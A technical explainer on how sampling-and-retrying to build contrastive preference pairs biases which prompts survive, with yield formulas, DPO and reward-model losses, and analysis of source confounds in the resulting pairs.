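# Selection Bias from Sampling and Retrying When a Model Generates Contrastive Training Examples

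## How contrastive examples are made by sampling and retrying

Preference training adjusts a language model, or a reward model that scores its output, using contrastive pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one desired and one undesired. Human annotators can write or rank the responses, but it is cheaper to have a model generate them and a program or second model label them. A model often gives the same kind of response many times in a row, so developers keep sampling until both kinds have appeared or they reach a set limit for that prompt. This filters the data, so the resulting pairs may not be representative of the original prompts and responses, a difference statisticians call selection bias.

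### One prompt, up to eight tries

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to stop endorsing whatever the user proposes. In one prompt from the paper, a researcher who is short of time asks a chatbot, "can I just AI-generate my conference reviews?" A response that tells the researcher to put self-care first is undesired, while one that brings up what reviewers owe to the people who wrote the papers is desired.

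Suppose the developer allows eight draws, and the model pushes back on this prompt one time in five (both numbers are invented for illustration). The first response endorses the plan, so the judge labels it undesired and the loop stores it. The next two also endorse the plan, and the loop doesn't use them. The fourth pushes back, so the loop stops and pairs response four, as chosen, with response one, as rejected. If all eight responses had endorsed the plan, which happens about one time in six at these settings, the loop would have discarded the prompt along with eight clear examples of undesired behavior.

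```
make_pair(x, N):
    chosen = none
    rejected = none
    repeat up to N times:
        y = sample a response to x
        if judge(x, y) is "desired":
            if chosen is none: chosen = y
        else:
            if rejected is none: rejected = y
        if chosen and rejected are both filled:
            return (x, chosen, rejected)
    return nothing            # x leaves the dataset
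```

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $N$ is the cap on how many responses the loop may draw for one prompt. The judge assigns the label. It can be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, a reward model with a threshold, or a language model applying a rubric. For example, the grader in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) answers yes or no to propositions such as whether a response contains a short apology. The pass rate $p$ is the probability that the judge labels a single draw desired. It depends on the prompt, the model, the sampling settings and the judge, so raising the sampling temperature or rewording the judge's instructions can change $p$ for the same $x$.

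The cap exists because the loop can get expensive. Assume independent draws, a fixed $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and no cap. With probability $p$ the first draw is desired, and the loop then waits on average $1/(1-p)$ more draws for an undesired one. With probability $1-p$ it is the other way round, and the wait is $1/p$. The expected total is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

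the formula that Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, use when they argue that sampling a prompt until it has produced a success and a failure is wasteful. At $p = 0.5$ the loop needs three draws on average. At $p = 0.2$ it needs a little over five, and at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$ about a hundred.

Many pipelines draw a fixed batch of responses instead of retrying. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a phone-operating agent's action had worked. They sampled five responses per input, sorted them into correct and incorrect, and excluded inputs whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, which left 559 pairs from 880 inputs. A retry loop with $N = 5$ would keep the same prompts if it used the same five draws, because both procedures produce a pair whenever both labels occur among the five. The loop costs less because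 it can stop early, but the batch leaves more responses to choose from.

Other methods change the prompt when plain resampling too rarely produces one side of the pair. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) trains a language model to judge answers, using eight sampled judgments per prompt. Where resampling cannot supply both a correct and an incorrect judgment, it prompts the model with a right hint and a wrong hint. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also worried that one side would be too rare, because models endorse the user by default. Their ten candidates per prompt mix ordinary responses with responses written from the viewpoint of someone else affected, and with responses to a version of the prompt retold by another person. This makes a contrasting pair more likely, but the two responses may come from different instructions.

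A similar loop appears in group-based reinforcement learning, which samples several responses per prompt and rewards each relative to the others. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the prompt supplies no gradient. Xu and Ding attribute the sample-until-both loop to DAPO, a widely cited method of this type, but DAPO's "dynamic sampling" is slightly different. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), DAPO samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose responses are all right or all wrong, and replaces them with other prompts, so a hard prompt gets no extra tries.

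### The losses that use the pairs

Developers feed the finished pairs either to a reward model or directly to the language model they want to change.

A reward model assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to a response. To learn that number from comparisons, the standard recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

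$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

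The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the logarithm has to be taken before the average, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. The logarithm also leaves the loss without an upper limit. When the rejected response scores far above the chosen one, the loss is roughly the gap between their scores, even if the reward model was right and the label was wrong.

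The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change it. The reward model therefore learns how responses to the same prompt compare, but gets no direct information about how good they are overall.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise expected reward while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that solves this problem can be written down exactly. It reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

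$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which is fortunate because nobody can afford to compute it. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. What remains is the DPO loss:

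$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the same model before DPO began. The ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely training has made a response, and $\beta$ times its logarithm serves as the reward. A gradient step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, by more when the current model ranks the pair in the wrong order. When $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of the reference, both logarithms are zero and every pair starts with a weighting factor of one half.

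In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Because the label is relative, every prompt yields a pair after exactly two draws, ties aside. The retry loop uses absolute labels, so two draws may both pass or both fail, and the loop then has to retry. Both losses average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, so a pair found on the second draw counts the same as one found on the fortieth.

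### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Papers often call this kind of sampling and filtering "rejection sampling", a term with an older and stricter meaning in statistics. There, it is a method for drawing from a target distribution $q(y)$ when one can only sample from another distribution $\pi(y)$. The method uses a constant $M$ large enough that $M\pi(y) \ge q(y)$ everywhere, draws $y$ from $\pi$, and accepts it with probability $q(y)/(M\pi(y))$. The chance of drawing a particular $y$ and then accepting it is $\pi(y)\cdot q(y)/(M\pi(y)) = q(y)/M$, which is proportional to $q(y)$, so the accepted samples follow the target exactly. This guarantee depends on using the right acceptance probability.

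Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, brought this version to preference data under the name RSO. They argued that DPO ought to learn from responses drawn from the optimal policy $\pi_r$, whereas its pairs usually come from some other model. Their target is therefore $\pi_r$, and they sample from a supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference. The ratio of the two distributions is $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, and the smallest valid $M$ is the largest value this ratio takes, $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$. Dividing one by the other removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the acceptance probability

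$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the sampler accepts a response half a point below the best one 37% of the time and a response a full point below 14% of the time. It accepts every response when $\beta$ is very large, and only the top-scoring response as $\beta$ approaches zero.

In practice, Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept 8, and took $r_{\max}$ from the candidates not yet accepted, so the match to the target is exact only in the limit of many candidates. They then paired the accepted candidates and labelled the pairs with a reward model. On Reddit summaries, with the DPO loss, a larger language model rated the trained model's summary above the reference text 71.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% when trained on ordinary samples. The gain on dialogue was smaller, from 39.6% to 41.0%. Of the four values of $\beta$ they tried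 (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best, which is evidence against trusting the reward model completely and keeping the top scorers.

Most language-model papers, however, use "rejection sampling" to mean keeping the top scorers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes sampling several responses to a prompt, ranking them, and fine-tuning on the best one or few. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* traces the name to the statistical method and notes that there is no canonical implementation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the term more broadly, for an evaluation step that retries a single response, rather than both sides of a contrastive pair, until a judge finds that it engages with the question. They drop the prompt after five failures.

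*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the looser meaning of rejection sampling to pairs. It draws 16 responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and considers all 120 pairs. It keeps a pair if $\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/\tau\big)$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the higher and lower scores and $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the scores must differ by more than about 1.7 points. The method does not retry and has no target distribution, so the number of pairs per prompt can range from none, when the responses score alike, to dozens, when their scores vary widely.

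The choice of judge greatly affects how many pairs pass. With 12,193 prompts from the WebGPT question-answering dataset and $\eta = 0.90$, a reward model trained only on WebGPT comparisons let through 3,449 pairs, so at least 8,744 prompts yielded no pairs. A reward model trained on more data let through 12,611 pairs from the same prompts and the same generating model.

The retry loop falls between the two meanings. For a single prompt, it is a valid but crude case of the statistical method, because it accepts a draw for the chosen side with probability one if the judge labels it desired and zero otherwise. If the draws are independent, chosen responses follow the model's own distribution restricted to responses the judge labels desired, and rejected responses follow the same distribution restricted to the rest. But no one specified a target distribution for the prompts, and the cap on retries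 determines which prompts stay in the dataset.

### Where the selection happens

Selection acts on the prompt, the response and the label. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like outputs in Google's Gemma models, shows traces of all three kinds of selection in a dataset small enough to inspect. The dataset has 280 DPO pairs. Each pair contrasts a calm response with a frustrated one to a user who has repeatedly rejected the model's attempts at an impossible number puzzle. The responses came from evaluations, without a retry loop.

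A prompt is included in the dataset only if sampling produces both kinds of response to it. In the Gemma data, the prompt includes the conversation so far, and later turns are over-represented. The paper attributes this to later turns being more common among the evaluation samples.

After a prompt is included, the pipeline must still choose a response for each side of the pair. The pseudocode above takes the earliest response for each side, while other pipelines take the responses with the highest and lowest scores. Khaki and colleagues compared two such rules on the same 10,300 prompts with the same reward model. The model trained on pairs of the best and worst responses scored 5.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4. The model trained on pairs of the best response and a random other response scored 5.07, slightly below the 5.12 it scored before preference training, although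 both rules beat that starting model on a different benchmark. The Gemma pairs lean towards middling frustration scores, again because the evaluations produced more of those.

The judge assigns the labels, and the loop stops as soon as it has one response with each label, whether or not the judge was right. For example, one chosen response in the Gemma data has a frustration score of 0, the calmest possible, even though it includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase."

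## Which prompts yield a pair and which drop out

A prompt drops out when all the responses the loop draws for it get the same label. If the draws are independent and the pass rate $p$ stays fixed while the loop runs, the chance of dropping out depends only on $p$ and the cap $N$.

### The yield formula

All $N$ draws get the desired label with probability $p^N$, and all $N$ get the undesired label with probability $(1-p)^N$. Both can't happen at once, and every other sequence of labels contains at least one of each kind. The prompt's yield, meaning the probability that it produces a pair within the cap, is therefore

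$$Y_N(p) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

Stopping early doesn't affect the yield, since the loop keeps the same prompts as a fixed batch of $N$ draws. Most published counts come from fixed batches, and they also apply to a retry loop with the same $N$. Papers on group-based reinforcement learning usually give the complement, the chance that a group of $G$ responses provides no contrast. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for this chance, as do Xu and Ding.

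| Pass rate $p$ | Yield, $N=8$ | Yield, $N=32$ | Yield, $N=128$ | Mean draws, $N=8$ | Mean draws, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3 |

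(Entries of 1.00 are rounded up from slightly less.)

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries is as likely to drop out as one it misses once in a hundred.

The last column is the uncapped mean, $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$. With a cap, the loop makes draw number $t+1$ only if the first $t$ labels all agree, which has probability $p^t + (1-p)^t$. Adding these probabilities to the first draw, which always happens, gives

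$$\mathbb{E}[\text{draws}] = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\big(p^t + (1-p)^t\big).$$

At $p = 0.01$ and $N = 8$, the loop makes 7.7 draws on average and finds a pair 7.7% of the time. That is about 100 draws per pair, the same as with no cap. So the cap saves draws by giving up on prompts that need many of them.

### A pool of 100 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100 prompts. On 40 of them the model almost never gives a desired response ($p = 0.01$), on another 40 it does so half the time, and on the remaining 20 it does so nine times in ten. With $N = 8$, the expected number of prompts that survive is

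$$40(0.077) + 40(0.992) + 20(0.570) \approx 3.1 + 39.7 + 11.4 = 54.2.$$

Hard prompts make up 40% of the pool but only about 6% of the dataset, and they use 57% of all draws. The middle group's share grows from 40% to 73%, while the easy group's goes from 20% to 21%. Because so few hard prompts survive, the average pass rate rises from 38% in the pool to 56% in the dataset, so a developer who tested the model only on the surviving prompts would overestimate its ability.

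A higher cap shrinks this distortion. The hard prompts make up 16% of the dataset at $N = 32$, 33% at $N = 128$ and almost exactly their original 40% at $N = 512$. But each extra pair takes more draws. Raising the cap from 8 to 128 adds 35 pairs and increases the total from about 545 draws to about 3,200, or 77 draws per additional pair.

None of this helps if $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, because the yield is then zero for every $N$. If the 40 hard prompts had $p = 0$, raising the cap would push the dataset towards two-thirds middle prompts and one-third easy ones, with no hard ones. Without a cap, the loop would never end. A pass rate of zero doesn't always mean that the task is beyond the model. If the answer key is wrong, the judge may reject every correct solution. For this reason, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, removed maths problems whose own reference solutions failed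 their answer checker. To get a pair from a prompt whose pass rate really is 0 or 1, the developer has to change $p$, for example by changing the instructions, the model or the judge.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a prompt can never yield a pair or just rarely does. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, where 512 responses from a small maths model were either all right or all wrong. Yet a problem that the model solves with probability $p = 0.001$ has a 60% chance of 512 failures in a row. Some of the 190 would probably yield a pair if the cap were several thousand responses, but few developers would sample that many.

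### Rare failures and settled behaviour

Let $q = 1-p$ be the probability that the model does something harmful in response to a prompt. When $q$ is small, the yield is approximately $Nq$. With a cap of $N = 8$, a thousand prompts give about 8 pairs when $q = 0.001$, about 77 when $q = 0.01$, and 992 when $q = 0.5$.

For a common fault like sycophancy this may be acceptable, since the loop finds plenty of examples. It suits rare but serious failures less well. The loop doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so a prompt that occasionally produces something dangerous gets no more tries than one that occasionally produces a clumsy sentence. In a deployed model, a failure rate of one in a thousand still means about a thousand harmful responses per million such requests. To have an even chance of catching one example from a single prompt, the cap would have to be about 69 tries for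 a one-in-a-hundred failure and about 693 for a one-in-a-thousand failure.

Prompts that the model already handles well drop out for the same reason. This matters little if the only aim is to repair faults, because a pair from such a prompt would mostly teach the model something it already does. But pairs can also preserve good behaviour. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests, which it now answers half the time, and the model already answers ordinary medical questions almost always. The loop produces many pairs in which the refusal is the chosen response, but hardly any in which a helpful medical answer is chosen over a needless refusal, because the model rarely refuses those questions. If training then makes the model more cautious in general, few pairs counteract the change, and in DPO the main remaining restraint is the term that ties the model to its reference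 copy. This is a prediction from the formula, and the size of the effect depends on how far the training to refuse generalizes to other prompts.

### Filters that need only one kind of response

The loop keeps prompts on which the model is inconsistent. This differs from the better-known bias towards easy prompts, which comes from a one-sided filter: a developer samples solutions and fine-tunes only on the correct ones. A prompt survives that filter with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which keeps rising as $p$ approaches 1. If the developer keeps every correct solution, a prompt contributes $Np$ examples on average, which favours easy prompts even more.

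The opposite happens when the desired response already exists, say because a person wrote it, and sampling only has to supply the undesired one. The yield is then $1-p^N$, which is highest where the model does worst. Applied to the pool of 100 prompts with eight draws each, these rules give very different training sets:

| What the developer keeps | Share with $p=0.01$ | Share with $p=0.5$ | Share with $p=0.9$ |
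|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One desired and one undesired response | 6% | 73% | 21% |
| One desired response | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Every desired response | 1% | 52% | 47% |
| One undesired response, to set against an existing answer | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The best-known audit of one-sided filtering is in *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), though it is now mostly of historical interest because the data came from GPT-3.5. It examined the part of MetaMathQA that adds new solutions to MATH training problems, which have human difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. Level 5 was the largest group of problems, but 51.1% of them received no new solution, and Level 5 accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions. Tong and colleagues attribute this to sampling the same number of responses for every problem, and propose sampling more for hard ones. They add that the bias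 is weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where correct answers are easy to get.

Human difficulty ratings are only a rough stand-in for $p$, which depends on the model. A stronger model would have covered more of Level 5. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter maths model found at least one correct answer to 90% of a set of MATH test problems with a little over 100 tries at each, and to more than 99% with enough tries.

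The same pattern occurs in software engineering, where a response is an agent's full run editing a code repository and a test suite is used to check whether the run succeeded. *SWE-smith* (2025) calls this pattern "easy data bias" and limits it by keeping at most three successful runs per task. According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), SWE-smith discarded about 61% of its collected runs because it kept only successes. That figure counts runs, so we can't infer from it alone how many tasks dropped out.

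In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two strong models attempt 27,661 tasks from four public collections, with 3 to 12 runs per task. The models solved 14,923 of the tasks at least once, so a filter that requires one success would drop 46% of them. The loss ranged from 29% to 56% across the collections. Tasks that a model fails every time are common enough that *FailForge* (2026) builds its training data specifically from them.

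Tool calling provides an example of the reverse filter. *TOUMAII* (2026) is a dataset of preference pairs for training models to call the right function with the right arguments. Each pair has a reference call as the chosen response and a model's attempt as the rejected one. Cleaning kept 46.8% of the 9.6 million candidate pairs. Most of the removed pairs had attempts that the scoring couldn't distinguish from the reference, so at least a quarter of all candidates dropped out because the model had, by that measure, already got the call right. Hard calls never drop out for lack of a correct response, because the reference supplies one.

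Some pipelines avoid dropping prompts by ranking responses instead of labelling them, as *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) does with reward-model scores. A pair may then contrast two good responses or two bad ones, so the "chosen" response is not necessarily acceptable.

### How many prompts drop out in practice

One shortcut is to put a model's average pass rate into the yield formula. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) does this to plan a small experiment in group-based reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with eight responses per question. Under one prompt template, the base model was right 0.08% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts that 99.4% of groups would be entirely wrong, so only about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would have any signal. A template with worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%, for which the formula predicts 80% mixed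 groups.

The first estimate is safe, because almost nothing can be mixed when almost nothing is right. The second is an upper limit. The yield curve bends downwards everywhere: for $N > 2$ its second derivative is

$$Y_N''(p) = -N(N-1)\big[p^{N-2} + (1-p)^{N-2}\big] < 0.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average yield over a set of prompts can't exceed the yield at their average pass rate, and the two are equal only if every prompt has the same $p$. For example, if a model with 18.3% accuracy solves every question at that rate, 80% of groups are mixed, but if it always solves 18.3% of the questions and never solves the others, no groups are mixed.

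Real prompt sets seem to partly resemble the second case. Song and colleagues plotted how often their models solved each task and found that the models solved most tasks either every time or never. Using few runs per task exaggerates this pattern, because even a task with $p = 0.5$ has a one-in-four chance of giving the same result in all three of three runs.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much sampling more responses per problem reduces uniform groups, in which the responses are all right or all wrong. They used maths problems from a public training set and two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model got every response right on 35.3% of problems with 4 responses each, and on 10.2% with 256 each. The base model, before that training, solved 26.5% of problems on a single try and 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. They conclude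 that uniform groups are a sampling artifact rather than a limitation of the model.

The counts support most of that claim. About seven in ten of the problems that looked perfect at 4 responses had produced at least one error by 256, which is 64 times as many responses. But one problem in ten still showed no error, and the base model still had no correct answer on nearly one in five. A retry loop with an ordinary cap of 8 or 16 drops those prompts whether or not the cause is an artifact.

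Outside mathematics, the most useful counts come from programming. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models each write eight solutions to 5,018 problems. They ran the solutions against test suites and, for each problem, kept at most one that passed and one that failed. This left between 6,379 and 6,573 solutions, depending on the model. The paper doesn't list the number of complete pairs, but it can be worked out from these totals. Every solution either passes or fails, so each problem should contribute at least one, and the number of solutions above 5,018 is the number of problems that contributed both. That gives between 1,361 and 1,555 pairs, or 27% to 31% of the problems, which means around 70% gave no pair.

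If every problem had the same pass rate, a yield of 29% at $N = 8$ would require $p$ to be about 0.04 or 0.96. A more plausible explanation is that the models nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve others. The sampling temperature was also low, at 0.4, which makes repeated responses more alike.

The breakdown by difficulty shows the same pattern. In one of the two source collections, 28% to 29% of introductory problems gave a pair by the same calculation, compared with 41% to 55% of the harder interview-style problems. A filter that kept only correct solutions would probably favor the introductory problems instead. In the second collection, difficulty made no consistent difference. An earlier step had already removed most of the very hard problems, so neither comparison shows how often those would give a pair.

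The phone-agent study by Guo and colleagues gives a wider range. Their 880 inputs produced 559 pairs, with up to two pairs per input, so between 280 and 559 inputs gave a pair and between 36% and 68% gave none. Some of these failed for reasons other than agreement among the five responses, because Guo and colleagues also excluded responses that were cut off or in the wrong format, along with inputs whose correct label was in dispute. The model they sampled had already trained on the same 880 inputs in three earlier stages, which probably made unanimous correct answers more common than they would be on fresh data.

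### Prompts drop out as the model improves

A model's pass rate changes as it trains. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run of GRPO, the most common group-based method, on MATH with eight responses per problem. Of the 16,882 steps, 58.8% produced groups in which every response earned the same reward, and this share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In a run by Xu and Ding with a larger model and a different set of maths problems, the share of responses in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. A developer who repeats the retry loop with each new version of a model can expect more prompts to drop out as the model masters them, leaving a set increasingly made up of prompts that are still difficult for it.

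In reinforcement learning, a prompt that yields nothing on one step can contribute later, when the model has changed, but a preference dataset built in a single pass has no later step. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed prompts through five runs with groups of eight and found that hard, slow-learning prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Each of the 156 prompts it tracked contributed in at least one run. The study also warns against blaming poor learning on missing data alone, since 22% of those prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

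Losing the extremes isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model on successful runs. The first version's runs came from all the tasks that their stronger models had solved, and the second's came only from tasks with both successes and failures. The second version solved 57.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and the first solved 54.2%. That is a difference of 18 tasks in one comparison, and neither version learned from contrastive pairs. Still, the result suggests that a developer may gain by deliberately removing always-solved tasks. The retry loop makes the same cut by default, even on prompts where the developer would have wanted to keep the rare failure.

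## What a pair teaches when its responses share a source, and when they do not

The retry loop distorts the choice of prompts, but its comparison for any one prompt can still be sound if both responses came from the same source, meaning the same model with the same instructions and sampling settings. Such pairs teach which responses the judge is more likely to accept. If the chosen responses came from one source and the rejected responses from another, the pairs also teach how to tell the sources apart.

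### Two draws from one source

For a given prompt, let $g(y)$ be the probability that the source writes response $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the judge labels $y$ desired. A language-model judge may label the same response differently on different readings, so $p(y)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The prompt's pass rate $p$ is the average of $p(y)$ over the responses the source writes.

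Whether the loop continues depends only on the labels so far, so given those labels, the responses are still independent draws, each from the model's responses with its label. The first desired response is therefore $y$ with probability $g(y)p(y)/p$, and the first undesired one is $y$ with probability $g(y)(1-p(y))/(1-p)$. Neither the cap nor the number of draws changes these probabilities. On a prompt with a pass rate of 1%, a desired response found on the fortieth draw is still a fair sample of the model's desired responses to that prompt.

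Now take a pair that consists of responses $a$ and $b$. Either $a$ was the desired draw and $b$ the undesired one, or the reverse. The pass rate contributes the same factor to both cases, so the odds are

$$\frac{P(a \text{ chosen})}{P(b \text{ chosen})} = \frac{g(a)\,p(a)\cdot g(b)\,(1-p(b))}{g(b)\,p(b)\cdot g(a)\,(1-p(a))} = \frac{p(a)/(1-p(a))}{p(b)/(1-p(b))}.$$

The source's own probabilities cancel. With $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the result is

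$$P(a \text{ chosen} \mid \{a,b\}) = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit} p(a) - \operatorname{logit} p(b)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\operatorname{logit} p(y)$ as the score. If the judge accepts $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ 60% of the time, their odds of acceptance are 9 and 1.5, so $a$ is the chosen response in six out of seven pairs that contain both. A reward model with enough data and capacity would recover $\operatorname{logit} p(y)$, up to a constant for each prompt.

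Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation in matched case-control studies. To study a rare disease, they match each patient with a similar healthy person and compare their histories. They can learn how much smoking, for example, multiplies the odds of the disease, but not how common the disease is, because they fixed the ratio of sick to healthy people in the study at one to one.

Contrastive pairs lose the prompt's base rate in the same way. Suppose the judge accepts two responses to one prompt 90% and 50% of the time, and two responses to another prompt 50% and 10% of the time. In both cases the better response wins 9 to 1, so the pairs look the same, even though the judge rejects the better response to the second prompt half the time. A developer who wants a reward model to decide whether a response is good enough to show a user needs the labels the loop discarded, or other data on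 absolute quality.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The source must stay the same throughout the loop. This fails if the developer raises the temperature after a few failures, or shows the model its earlier attempts.
- The judge must label each response without reference to the others.
- The label must be the only reason a response enters the pair. A pipeline that takes the highest and lowest scorers from a batch picks extremes, which are not fair draws.

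Nothing in the derivation requires the judge to be right. The score it yields is the judge's tendency to accept a response, mistakes included.

If the judge is deterministic, such as an answer checker that always gives a given response the same verdict, $p(y)$ is either 0 or 1 and its logit is infinite. The correct response is then preferred to the incorrect one in every pair, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between their scores gets. The size of the gap therefore depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer regularises it. The pairs also never compare two correct responses, so they don't determine how correct responses should rank against each other.

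In practice a scorer can't memorise every response, so it has to rely on features. The derivation still holds if $p(y)$ is redefined as the pass rate among the source's responses that share $y$'s features, which is usually above 0 and below 1. For example, if 80% of a model's solutions to a problem are right when they include a final check, and 50% are right when they don't, the scorer learns to prefer solutions with a check by 4 to 1. Even with a single source, it would learn the same preference for a habit that only accompanies right answers, such as a confident tone.

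### Chosen from one source, rejected from another

Suppose now that desired responses come from a source $g^+$ and undesired ones from a source $g^-$, with the same judge filtering both. The source probabilities no longer cancel. Repeating the calculation adds a term to the score:

$$s(y) = \operatorname{logit} p(y) + \log\frac{g^+(y)}{g^-(y)},$$

again up to a constant for each prompt. The new term is positive for any response that the chosen source is more likely to write than the rejected source, whatever the judge thinks of it. If the developer skips the judge and simply treats everything from one source as desired, the first term disappears. Any lesson about quality then has to come from the difference between the sources.

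Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a general version of this for DPO. They assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO therefore acts as if the reward were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, and inserting the two filtered sources for $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ gives the score above.

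Suppose the phrase "great question" has no bearing on quality, but appears in 60% of responses from the chosen source and 20% of those from the rejected source. Only the chosen response contains the phrase in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected response contains it in $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$. The remaining 44% of pairs give no information about the phrase, because both responses contain it or both lack it. When only one response contains the phrase, it is six times as likely to be the chosen one, so a trained scorer adds $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ points to responses that contain it.

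The phrase's effect is large enough to outweigh a real difference in quality. A response the judge accepts half the time has odds of 1, and one accepted 80% of the time has odds of 4. If only the weaker response contains the phrase, the scorer rates it higher, by 6 to 4.

DPO can amplify the effect because the exponent $1/\beta$ is usually large. Suppose the reference model is also the rejected source, so it uses the phrase 20% of the time, and suppose the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the response. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy uses the phrase 60% of the time, as often as the chosen source does. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figure is 90%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, nearly every response would contain the phrase. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the actual increase should be smaller.

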